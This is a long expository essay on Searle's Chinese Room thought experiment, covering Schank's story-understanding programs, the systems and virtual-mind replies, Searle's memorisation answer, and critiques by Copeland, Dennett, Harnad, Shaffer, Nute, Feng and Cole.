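# Searle's Chinese Room, the Systems Reply, and Accounts of Understanding Based on Valence and Control

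## What Searle argued in 1980

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand a language merely by running a program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book for handling the characters. The person would not understand the exchange, and Searle argued that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either. The most common reply is that the person is only one part of a larger system, which may understand Chinese even though the person does not. The broader dispute is about whether the right program is enough for a mind or whether it also matters what runs the program.

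Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints its main articles with comments from other researchers. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal at the time, recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that he found the manuscript trivial on a quick reading. It was published with twenty-seven commentaries and became the journal's most influential main article. The computer scientist Pat Hayes even defined cognitive science as the ongoing attempt to show that Searle was wrong. Harnad's impression was that most people who had written about the argument thought it was a bad one, even among those who agreed that computers cannot understand.

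### The programs he was attacking

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. One of them was SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies as the program Searle used as his example. Schank used "script" to mean a stored outline of how a familiar event usually goes. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, sits down, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

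Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* includes a sample session. In the story, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, John orders lobster, the service is quick, and John leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention John eating or paying, or who brought the lobster, but SAM printed that John ate lobster, the waiter brought it, and John paid the bill. When asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, SAM printed "Probably."

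The program matched each sentence to an event in the script and filled in the events between, so that every action led to a state that made the next action possible. It answered "why" questions from a small table of goals, with eating at the top, steps such as ordering and paying below it, and minor acts such as getting a menu below those. For a minor act, it looked up the next step the act served, so it answered that the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order". For a step such as going to the restaurant, it looked up the main goal and answered "so John could eat". These answers are sensible, but the lookup would run the same way if someone replaced every word in the table with a number.

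Searle's own examples are about hamburgers. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's machines could print the same answer.

Searle distinguishes two views of such a performance. Supporters of what he calls strong AI hold that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather. Searle has no objection to weak AI, and his arguments concern only strong AI.

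It is less clear who held the strong version. Searle says in a footnote that he does not ascribe it to Schank, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Schank in 1978 using "understand" in a narrow technical sense, to mean building a causal chain that links the events in a story. By 2015 Schank denied that any computer understands what people tell it. Searle did have real opponents in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. He reports that they had written that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in humans. Even so, Harnad complains that Searle criticized a label no one was quite ready to accept. He restates the target as computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states, which many researchers did defend.

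### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, which he could not tell apart from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. He understands the rules. They identify the characters by shape alone, which is all he means by calling the symbols "formal". The people outside then give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which shapes in the new batch.

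Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program". The room thus has the same parts as Schank's set-up, with a man in place of the computer.

The idea of a man with a rule book acting as a computer was already old in 1980. In 1948 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described a "paper machine", a chess program written as instructions for a person to carry out by hand. The person did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols were chess moves.

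Searle then supposes that the programmers write such good rules, and the operator becomes so practised at following them, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Schank's programs, which handled a few questions about restaurants, could not do this. Granting his opponents a much better program doesn't weaken Searle's argument, because he wants a conclusion that holds for every program, however good.

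The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, and the operator answers those too. To a reader outside the room, both sets of answers are equally good. The operator answers the English questions because he knows what the words mean, but he answers the Chinese ones by matching shapes. The English case works like the control in an experiment, since the same person answers equally well in both languages but understands only one of them. Understanding therefore cannot consist in giving good answers. Searle adds that it cannot consist in having the program either, because in the Chinese case the operator has the whole program and still understands nothing.

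Searle calls it "quite obvious" that the operator understands no Chinese, and hence that Schank's computer understands no stories. He is more careful in arguing against the second claim of Strong AI, that the program explains human understanding. He thinks the case shows that a program is not sufficient for understanding. He takes it only to suggest that programs contribute nothing to understanding, and says outright that he has not demonstrated this.

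Some critics had pointed out that understanding comes in degrees and that the word is vague. Searle agrees but thinks this doesn't affect his argument. He understands stories well in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. He needs only clear cases where understanding is present and clear cases where it is absent, and he considers the computer a clear case of absence, along with his car and his adding machine.

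Gottfried Leibniz described an earlier, similar thought experiment in the *Monadology*. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside, and argued that the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Searle in effect makes the visitor one of the working parts, and asks about understanding rather than perception.

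### Four terms

Four technical words recur throughout the dispute.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them regardless of what they mean. Someone who knows no Finnish can alphabetize a list of Finnish words using syntax alone.

Semantics is what symbols mean or refer to. It is a semantic fact about English that "hamburger" stands for a hamburger.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intending to do things. The belief that it is raining is about the rain, and a craving for chocolate is about chocolate. In Searle's view, a vague anxiety with no object lacks intentionality.

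Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. The usual comparison is to a doorstop, which can be a brick, a wedge of rubber or a heavy book, as long as it holds the door open. If pain and belief are like that, silicon could have them just as neurons could, provided its states stood in the right causal relations. Searle's attack applies most directly to computationalism, the version of functionalism in which the causal roles are steps in a computation.

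Searle argues that the operator in the room has the syntax of Chinese but not the semantics. He also makes a more general claim, that syntax is not enough for semantics. He could be right about the operator even if the general claim were false.

### The argument in three steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument that stays close to the room the "narrow" one, and sets it out roughly like this:

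1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore Strong AI is false.

Searle argues against a general rule by giving a single counterexample. The word "thereby" matters because a native speaker of Chinese could also sit in the room, and she would understand the questions, but none of her understanding would come from the program.

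The word "anything" in the first step comes from computationalism, the theory Searle is attacking. Computationalists hold that the same program can run on very different hardware and that the differences do not matter to the mind. If so, anything that runs the program must have the mental state, including a man. Harnad regards this as the weak spot of computationalism. Normally nobody can check from the inside whether another being has a mind. But if a mental state is just a computational state, an investigator can put himself into that computational state and see whether the mental state comes with it. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

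Since the argument is valid, a critic who wants to save Strong AI must reject one of the first two steps, and the well-known replies differ over which. Defenders of the systems reply grant that the operator understands no Chinese, but they say he is only part of what runs the program, so they reject the second step as stated. Defenders of the virtual mind reply reject the first step. They say Strong AI requires only that running the program create a mind that understands, and that this mind need not be the same thing as whatever runs the program.

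Proponents of the robot reply do not dispute the three steps. They accept that a program confined to a room would not understand, but say the same program might understand if cameras and limbs connected it to the world. Searle points out that this already concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols.

The brain simulator reply, in which the program imitates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with the robot reply because its defenders concede Searle's point about ordinary language programs. But a brain simulation is also a program, so anyone who thinks it would understand Chinese merely by running still believes in Strong AI and has to reject one of the first two steps for this program.

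Other critics reject the second step more directly. They suggest that the operator might understand Chinese without being aware of it, that no human could run such a program, or that the case is so unfamiliar that we should put little trust in our intuitions about it. A related objection is that we judge whether other people understand from their behaviour, so we should judge the room the same way. Searle replies that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

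### Understanding and consciousness

The operator knows that he understands no Chinese because he notices that the stories mean nothing to him, and he would say so if anyone asked. His testimony bears directly on whether he consciously understands Chinese. It settles whether he understands any Chinese at all only if understanding has to be conscious, or at least available to consciousness.

Understanding and consciousness are different things, at least on the face of it. One could hold that a program might understand English while feeling nothing. A robot might also have the consciousness of a dog, with desires and some beliefs, and not understand a word of any language. The 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. Searle later tied the two notions together, holding that a state with intentionality of its own must at least be capable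 of becoming conscious. Thirty years after the paper, he summed up its result as showing that running a program is "not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift to include consciousness.

Harnad, who accepts Searle's argument against pure computationalism, thinks it was about consciousness from the start, under another name. On his reading, the argument depends completely on understanding being a conscious state that a person can truthfully report having or lacking. He admits that Searle has no real defence against a critic who says the operator understands unconsciously, but thinks Searle needs none. We do say that a man "knows" a telephone number he cannot recall if his fingers can still dial it. But Harnad says that writing letters for a lifetime without being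 able to read them would be more like sleepwalking, and that nobody means this by understanding a language.

This is a plausible account of how people ordinarily use the word. It is much less clear that a scientific theory of understanding should have to follow that usage, and a functionalist will say that the account begs the question. The operator's report is good evidence that following the rules gives him no conscious grasp of Chinese. To conclude from this that there is no understanding, Searle needs a further premise about what understanding is, and he did not argue for that premise in 1980.

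### What Searle did not claim

Searle believed that machines can think, although readers sometimes take the Chinese Room as an argument that they cannot. Towards the end of the paper he asks, "Could a machine think?" and answers that obviously it could, because we are such machines. An artificial machine could think too, if someone built one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. Other materials might also work, since Martians might have minds even though their brains are made of different stuff. Searle treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

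Searle even allows that a digital computer can think, in a sense he regards as trivial. If anything that fits the description of some program counts as a digital computer, then brains are digital computers, because they fit many such descriptions, and brains think. But he denies that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

Searle treated thought and feelings alike, whereas people often say that a computer might reason but could never fall in love or be in pain. He held that love and pain are neither harder nor easier than thought, because simulating any of them is different from having it. A simulated fire does not burn down the neighbourhood, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

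Searle holds that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that any other mechanism would need equal powers to produce it. He does not say which powers these are. In the abstract, he presents the claim about brains as an empirical assumption, separate from his claim that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality. The room is an argument only for the second claim, so someone could accept everything he says about the operator and still doubt that intentionality has much to do with biology.

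## The systems reply and Searle's answer to it

Before Searle published the Chinese Room, he presented it to AI researchers, and many objected that the operator is only part of the computer. The operator works with a ledger of rules, scratch paper and "data banks" of Chinese symbols, and he does only one of the jobs that produce the answers. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands the stories even though the operator does not.

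The operator corresponds to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the chip that carries out the instructions. Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, points out that the CPU is just one of a computer's many components. If people ever build thinking computers, he says, the CPUs inside them will be parts of systems that think, but will not think themselves.

The systems reply is more plausible when the rule book is understood as a set of general methods rather than a phrase book. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple example. People outside the room can ask, in Chinese, for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. No list of stored answers would be long enough, so the book must contain a general method for adding and carrying, as well as rules for converting Chinese numerals. It needs equally general rules for geography, history and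 open conversation. Nearly everything that makes the answers good is therefore in the rules and records. The operator only carries out the rules, so if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is unlikely to be him.

A whole can have an ability that its parts lack. For example, no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle accepts this, and in a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books he compared mental states to the liquidity of water, which is a real feature of the water but not of any one molecule. So he cannot reject the systems reply merely because no part of the system understands Chinese.

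### Who plays Turing's chess?

Turing's "paper machine", a chess program that a person carries out by hand, is a simpler case of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version set in a closed room. The operator follows an instruction book, writes down strings such as "N-KB3" (a knight move in the older chess notation), and slides them under the door. Someone outside moves the pieces on a board and slides back a reply. The operator has never heard of chess, but a spectator who saw only the board might think that someone in the room played it very well.

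Who is playing? The operator produces the moves, but he isn't trying to win and couldn't tell whether he had won. Turing wrote the instructions, but he might be asleep during the game, and the instructions may lead to positions he never considered. That leaves the whole arrangement of man, book and paper, or nobody, if what goes on in the room is only a simulation of chess.

Most people would probably say that the opponent is playing against something, and the obvious candidate is the whole arrangement. This seems right if playing requires only choosing legal and effective moves. In a fuller sense, a player also knows that it is a game and wants to win, and the example gives no reason to think that either is true of the arrangement. Chess is also a favourable case for the systems reply, because a knight does not stand for anything outside the game, so following the rules may be most of what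 there is to playing. Since the Chinese word for hamburger does stand for something outside the conversation, one could agree that the system plays chess and still deny that it understands Chinese.

Suppose the operator memorises the instructions and works out the moves in his head. If someone asks whether his king is in danger, he won't understand the question, even though the routine he is following may just have moved the king out of check. Memorising the book has changed where the instructions are stored, but not which moves they produce or how they select them. If the whole arrangement was playing chess before, it is hard to see why this change would stop it, and if nothing was playing chess before, the change has not made anything start.

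### The memorisation answer

Searle's main response to the systems reply is to make the same change to the Chinese Room. Let the operator memorise the ledger and the data banks and do all the calculations in his head. He can even leave the room and work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese, Searle says, and neither does the system, because the system is now "just a part of him". Written out in full, the argument has seven steps:

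1. The operator memorises all the rules and records and carries out every step in his head.
2. The whole system is then inside him.
3. He still understands no Chinese.
4. If he understands no Chinese, then nothing inside him understands Chinese.
5. So the memorised system does not understand Chinese.
6. If the system of man and paper had understood Chinese, memorising the paper would not have removed that understanding.
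7. So the system of man and paper did not understand Chinese either.

The first two steps are part of the story, so objecting that nobody has that good a memory misses the point. Supporters of the systems reply can hardly reject step 6, since they hold that it makes no difference what the system is made of or where its parts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this step with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's well-known case of Otto, a man with memory loss who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in their heads. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook can be part of Otto's mind, while Searle moves what was written down into the man's head.

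Some people doubt step 3. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling, as he used them to solve problems, that he had begun to understand multiplication. The operator might also come to understand something, but Damper had a teacher and knew he was doing sums, while the operator doesn't know he is answering questions. Most supporters of the systems reply grant step 3 anyway.

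The remaining step, step 4, amounts to the claim that if the operator contains the whole system, he has whatever understanding it has. Searle presents this as obvious, and his only stated reason is that the system is part of the man.

Searle would not need step 4 if the operator and the system were identical, because the system would then lack anything the operator lacked. But the man does not become the system by memorising it, though people sometimes say he does. He existed before he learned the rules, he speaks English, and he can stop following the program whenever he likes. Block adds that the other components are still there. The man used to copy symbols between sheets of scratch paper and now copies them between mental substitutes for those sheets, so he is still doing the CPU's job while also simulating the rest of the machine. Searle more accurately says that the system is part of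 the man, which means he needs a principle about wholes and parts.

### Copeland's analysis

The most careful study of this principle is *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, by the philosopher Jack Copeland. He starts with the original version of the thought experiment, where the operator sits among his papers. In that version, Searle argues from a fact about the operator to a conclusion about the system that contains him. Copeland compares this with arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid.

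Damper objects that companies are a poor comparison because company law creates them so that they can own and trade things as a person does. This is true but does not help Searle. One counterexample is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid, and nerve cells can serve as the counterexample instead of companies.

Searle's memorisation answer puts the system inside the operator, so he now argues from whole to part, from what the man lacks to what the system inside him lacks. Copeland agrees that this argument becomes valid if we add two premises: the system is part of the man, and if someone cannot do a thing, then no part of him can do it. He calls the second premise Searle's "Part-Of" principle and thinks it is false.

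In his counterexample, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch, and imprint a program on a small area of his brain without harming any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Wires carry the formulas in and the proofs out. The man watches them on a screen without understanding them, so a part of him can prove theorems that he himself can't.

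Searle could reply that the man can now prove theorems, since part of his brain does. In the best step of his argument, Copeland answers that the man sincerely denies he can. If we dismiss his denial, we should also dismiss the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's whole argument depends on accepting that denial. So Searle must give up either the Part-Of principle or the operator's testimony.

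The story is far-fetched, and Damper finds it totally implausible. It also differs from the memorised Chinese Room in a way that might matter, because the kidnapped man only watches the program, while the operator deliberately carries out every step. In the chess case, however, someone can follow every instruction attentively and never learn that the instructions add up to a game. This counts against arguing that a person who does all the work himself must have access to its result. Searle can't easily object, since his own example depends on a man who does all the steps without understanding what they are for.

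A narrower principle might still hold. Perhaps a part of a person can prove theorems when the person cannot, but only a whole person can understand. Copeland doubts that Searle can say this, because Searle sees nothing odd in the claim that his brain understands English, and a brain is a part of a person. Searle could instead restrict the principle to conscious understanding, and hold that a person's head cannot contain a second mind whose thoughts the person does not notice. That is a substantial claim, and Searle did not defend it in 1980.

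Copeland finds the same fault in Searle's later argument against neural networks. Searle imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English and who act as the network's units, which switch one another on and off. None of them understands Chinese, so Searle concluded that the gym doesn't either, and that the network wouldn't. The first conclusion again moves from the parts to the whole. Copeland also objects to the second, because Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack what the real thing has. The gym's failure to understand Chinese is therefore no evidence that the network it simulates wouldn't understand it.

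### Boden and Haugeland on levels

In *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, Margaret Boden (1988) argues that Searle makes a category mistake, which means crediting one kind of thing with a property that belongs to another kind. Gilbert Ryle's example was a visitor to Oxford who has seen all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Boden was discussing Searle's version of the robot reply, in which the operator sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. She says that it is people who see things and understand English, and that their brains make this possible without doing it themselves. If the operator has taken the brain's place, we should not expect him to understand what the robot hears.

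Boden also notes that the operator, unlike a CPU, has a point of view. By putting a conscious man in the CPU's place, Searle invites readers to look at the system from the position of one component.

Searle denies the premise, since he is happy to say that his brain understands English. If Boden is right that only persons understand, we have reason not to look for understanding in the operator's role, but no reason to think that a man with a ledger and some paper makes up a person. Supporters of the systems reply would also need to explain how the whole system could be one.

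John Haugeland objects to what the experiment tests. In a 2002 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that Searle asks what it would be like if Searle himself consciously carried out the operations that, according to the theory, are enough to produce "another mind". The theory predicts that this other mind will understand, but it does not predict that the man carrying out the operations will share that understanding, any more than it predicts that a CPU will.

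The most damaging point seems to be that the operator's report doesn't favor either side. He would say that he understands no Chinese if Searle is right, and he would say the same if Strong AI is right and understanding belongs to the system he runs. His report would count against the view that running the program must give understanding to whoever runs it, which the word "anything" in the first step of the narrow argument can suggest. But few defenders of Strong AI would accept that reading once they had noticed it.

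### "Bits of paper"

Searle was somewhat embarrassed to give the memorisation answer, because he found the systems reply too implausible to need an answer. He wrote that its supporters accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but think that the man together with "bits of paper" might. He could not see how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" would believe this.

This is more an expression of disbelief than an argument, and it led to a public quarrel. In 1981 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper with a critical commentary in their collection *The Mind's I*. Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 and accused them of fabricating a quotation. They had quoted him as writing "a few slips of paper" where he had written "bits of paper", and had repeated the misquotation five times. Dennett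 replied in June. He apologised for the error, said it was inadvertent, and denied that any part of their case depended on it.

Searle thought the wording mattered a great deal, because a few slips of paper would be a tiny program and he had never said the program was small. Dennett complained that even the correct phrase makes the system sound like a man with some paper. He suggested comparing the man alone with the man plus the Library of Congress and its staff. It is much less obvious that this larger system could have no powers beyond the man's.

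Searle had written to Dennett that however big the program was, the paper it was written on added nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it did. The claim was that the whole system has new powers, not that it gives them to the man. Searle had also said that denying that his brain understands English was like saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Dennett replied that a stomach digests pizza, but it would be odd to say that it eats pizza, and looking for the part of a person that enjoys pizza would be a waste of time. He thought understanding was more like enjoying than digesting.

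Searle replied that Dennett had misstated his argument. He had never claimed that a system must lack whatever its parts lack. He accepted the distinction between the system and its parts but considered it irrelevant, because neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. Both have only the shapes and the rules, even if the system is as big as the Library of Congress. A Chinese speaker's brain can attach meanings to the characters, he argued, but adding paper to the brain of someone who speaks no Chinese doesn't give it that capacity.

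This response is better than the remark about ideology, because supporters of the systems reply do need to explain how the symbols come to mean anything to the system. But it also reverses the order of the argument. In 1980, Searle used the operator's failure to understand to show that handling symbols is not enough for meaning. In the 1982 reply, he says that the system does not understand because it has only symbols and rules. That follows only if handling symbols is not enough for meaning, which is what the example was meant to show. He then illustrates the point with the memorising operator again, which relies on the assumption that nothing in the man can understand Chinese if the man himself does not.

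Dennett and Searle also disagreed about what else a mind could require. Dennett pointed out that a running program has real causal powers. For example, a computer that runs an oil refinery actually controls it rather than simulating control. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a chip could, in principle, control a human body in all its activities, and he asked what further power a brain could have that would make no difference to behaviour. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed even though they work quite differently inside. In the same way, two systems could behave identically although only one of them had a mind. The comparison shows that this is possible, but not which kind of system the Chinese Room is.

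### The charge of begging the question

Searle also argued that the systems reply assumes the point in dispute, and several of his critics agree. The only reason he could find for thinking that the system understands Chinese was that it has the right inputs and outputs and a program connecting them. But the example was meant to cast doubt on whether these are enough for understanding. Copeland accepts Searle's charge against anyone who asserts that the system understands, and he is careful not to assert it himself.

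Searle added that the systems reply would lead to absurd results. If inputs, outputs and a program are enough for understanding, then his stomach might understand things, since at some level of description it also processes information. A defender will say that the stomach runs the wrong program and can't hold a conversation. Searle anticipated this objection, arguing that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people outside the room, who could also treat food as information if they liked. His argument is weak as it stands, because the room will give sensible answers to new questions whether or not anyone interprets them, and nobody has found a comparable way to interpret what a stomach does. To defend it, Searle would need to show that running a program is itself only a matter of interpretation.

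*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* makes the opposite complaint, that Searle leaves his claim unsupported. Once the operator has memorised the program, he produces the Chinese himself, so we can no longer deny that he speaks the language, and Searle needs a separate reason to deny that he understands it. Searle does have such a reason, because the operator cannot tell anyone what the Chinese word for hamburger refers to. This is good evidence that the operator does not understand Chinese, but it does not settle whether the system does.

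The same difficulty affects a more recent defence of Searle. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) compares how the operator responds to a joke in English and to the same joke in Chinese. Presumably he laughs at the English joke, but responds to the Chinese one with characters that express amusement while finding nothing funny. The example shows clearly what the man's experience lacks, but supporters of the systems reply already agree that the man lacks it.

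### Harnad's defence of Searle

Harnad at first thought that both sides were right, because a program that nobody runs understands nothing, but a running program might be part of what an understanding system is. In the late 1980s he joined an online discussion group on AI, intending to settle the matter with his own criticism, but he found the objections to Searle there so bad that he spent his time rebutting them instead.

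His defence applies "Searle's Periscope" to the version in which the operator memorises the program. If hardware doesn't matter to the mind, and this operator understands no Chinese, then no computer running the program understands it either. Anyone who objects that a man is the wrong kind of hardware concedes that hardware matters.

Harnad calls the memorised version "decisive". He dismisses the claim that something else inside the operator understands Chinese as an ad hoc speculation made up to protect a theory, and says that even creationism could survive with speculations of this order. But he also says that such speculations show that Searle's argument "is not a proof". He considers the argument the only plausible prediction from what we know.

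It follows from Harnad's appeal to hardware that if the program produces no understanding when it runs in the operator's head, it produces none in a computer. But whether it produces any in his head is the original question, and the operator's report answers that only if any understanding would be his. So Harnad needs the Part-Of principle as much as Searle does.

Searle's charge of ad hoc speculation is half right. Computationalists did not invent the idea of an understanding system in the operator's head to escape his argument. Their theory already implied that understanding would occur wherever the right program runs, so it is not ad hoc for them to accept that it occurs here. But the only evidence for this hidden understanding is the good Chinese answers, and the point of Searle's example is that we should not rely on those. Someone without prior sympathy for computationalism would have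 little reason to believe in this understanding. Damper suspects that Searle's opponents would heartily agree with Harnad that the argument is not a proof.

### Shaffer's modal version and Nute's answer

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Michael Shaffer (2009) tries to repair the systems reply so that it no longer assumes its conclusion. He sets out Searle's argument in nine lines. The first six only describe the room and its occupant. The seventh is that if all this is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. The eighth is that it is possible, and the ninth is the conclusion.

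Shaffer thinks the usual systems replies fail because they simply declare that the room understands, or that the occupant does in some sense. He proposes that functionalists instead make a weaker claim, which doesn't require them to assert that the room understands anything. They should claim only that there is a possible world where, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules. Such a world involves no contradiction and might be ours. Shaffer takes the seventh line of Searle's argument to rule out all such worlds. Searle has given no reason to rule them out, so his argument fails.

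Donald Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answers that Shaffer has misread the seventh line. The claim that syntax is not sufficient for meaning means only that syntax does not *always* bring meaning with it, but Shaffer takes it to mean that syntax *never* does. Searle needs only one possible world with the right syntax and no meaning, even if other worlds have both.

Shuyi Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, agrees with Nute about the reading but thinks that both of them stop too early. In the notation of modal logic, where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly", the two positions are:

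- Strong AI: □(syntax → meaning)
- Searle: ◇(syntax and no meaning)

They contradict each other. To refute Searle, Shaffer's imagined world would have to show that the Strong AI position is at least possible, written ◇□(syntax → meaning). In S5, a standard system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so Strong AI would then be true. Showing that Strong AI is possible in this sense is therefore as hard as showing that it is true. A mathematician who sees no contradiction in a conjecture has not shown that it could be true, because a false conjecture is false in every possible world. Likewise, Shaffer's failure to find a contradiction in his world does not show that the world is possible in the sense he needs. Feng adds that Nute has not vindicated Searle either, since correcting someone's reading of a premise does not show that the premise is true.

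Feng is right about the logic, but the formal dispute does not address the systems reply. The first six lines describe a world where the occupant understands no Chinese, but Searle needs one where nothing at all understands it. Even on Nute's weaker reading, then, the seventh line depends on the inference Copeland objected to, that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the occupant doesn't.

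A defender of AI also may not have to claim so much. The claim could be that the right program produces understanding in every world with our laws of nature, rather than in every possible world. A world with different laws, where syntax exists without meaning, would not refute this. This is probably the best use for Shaffer's example, which he describes in terms of laws of nature. Logic cannot settle whether our world has a law by which the right program produces understanding.

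### What the systems reply establishes

Block separates two claims that usually go together under the name "systems reply". The negative claim is that the operator's failure to understand Chinese does not imply that the system fails to understand it. The positive claim is that the system does understand Chinese.

The negative claim is correct. It holds for both the original room, where the operator is part of the system, and the memorised version, where the system is part of the operator, unless someone can defend a principle about parts and wholes that Searle only assumed. Copeland distinguishes this claim from the systems reply and shows that one can accept it without being enthusiastic about AI. He thinks, for example, that Schank's program SAM understood nothing. Damper sees less of a difference between the two, because many people who give the systems reply may mean only that the system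 *could* understand.

None of this shows that the system does understand. A company can sell things its cleaner has never sold, but it doesn't follow that this company has sold anything. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that supporters of the systems reply cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it. The demand for a location seems misplaced, for the reasons Boden and Dennett gave, but the demand for some criterion is fair, because without one, saying that the system understands adds nothing to saying that it answers well.

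The systems reply shows that Searle has not proved that the system lacks understanding, but it does not show that the system has any. How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) places it on the defenders of AI, arguing that Searle's argument puts in doubt the belief that a symbol-handling system can understand, so the belief needs positive support. That is reasonable advice for someone who believes in Strong AI. But Searle claimed to have refuted Strong AI, which requires more than showing that its supporters have not yet made their case.

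## Could one head hold two minds?

Supporters of the systems reply still have to say who does the understanding. "The system" is not a very satisfying answer, because it sounds odd to say that a man, a ledger and a stack of paper together understand a story. Schank was unclear about this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributes understanding to the computer in the title of his 1978 paper, but to the program in the text.

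Supporters of the virtual mind reply agree that the operator understands no Chinese. They say that running the program may create a new mind, and that this mind, rather than the whole system, would understand Chinese. It would depend on the operator and his paper but be distinct from each of them and from the two together. If so, Searle attacked a badly worded claim. Defenders of AI should have said that running the right program creates an understanding of Chinese, and left open whose understanding it is, rather than saying that the computer understands Chinese.

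The word "virtual" comes from computing. *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) explains that people can interpret a running program at several levels, such as ones and zeros, instructions in the programming language LISP, or sentences of English. Similarly, a video game console can run two characters at once, a clever one who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console is not both clever and stupid, so these traits belong to the characters rather than to the console.

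The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Sloman and Croucher. It makes Searle's memorisation answer harder to defend. Ned Block and the philosopher David Cole say that an operator who had memorised the system would resemble a case of multiple personality. One person in the head would speak only English and the other only Chinese, so we could not infer from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese what the Chinese speaker understood.

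### Cole's two speakers

Cole developed the reply in papers from 1991 and 1994. He begins with what the people outside the room talk about, which Searle left vague. Schank's programs answered only third-person questions, and it is easy to imagine such answers with nobody behind them. In an unrestricted conversation, the people outside could also ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", or what the speaker thinks of Mao.

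The answers would not express the operator's own memories or opinions. He may be a tall Californian who had eggs for breakfast, while the characters he hands out describe a short speaker who lives in Shanghai and had rice porridge. He contributes only his hard work, and an equally careful operator with different memories and politics would hand out the same characters. Cole concludes that *if* running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to a person distinct from the operator, whose beliefs and desires come from the program and its database. The operator's failure to understand Chinese is then no evidence that this person doesn't exist.

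So far, this person could still be the whole system. Cole has a further argument against that:

1. A single program could answer questions in both Chinese and Korean.
2. The Chinese answers could express one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers another. Each speaker could deny knowing the other's language.
3. If there are minds behind the answers, they have incompatible properties, so they are two minds and not one.
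4. There is only one operator and only one system, and two different minds cannot both be identical to the same thing.
5. So the minds are not identical to the operator or to the system.

Step 4 allows one of the two minds to be the system, but there would be no reason to pick the Chinese speaker over the Korean one. Cole thinks this shows that minds and persons are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

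A supporter of the systems reply can answer that the system might understand Chinese through one part of its organisation and Korean through another, just as a house can have a hot kitchen and a cold cellar without contradiction. Cole's argument is more convincing if the understander has to be a *person*, with one set of beliefs about who it is. That requirement is reasonable, since the speaker in an unrestricted conversation would keep referring to itself as "I".

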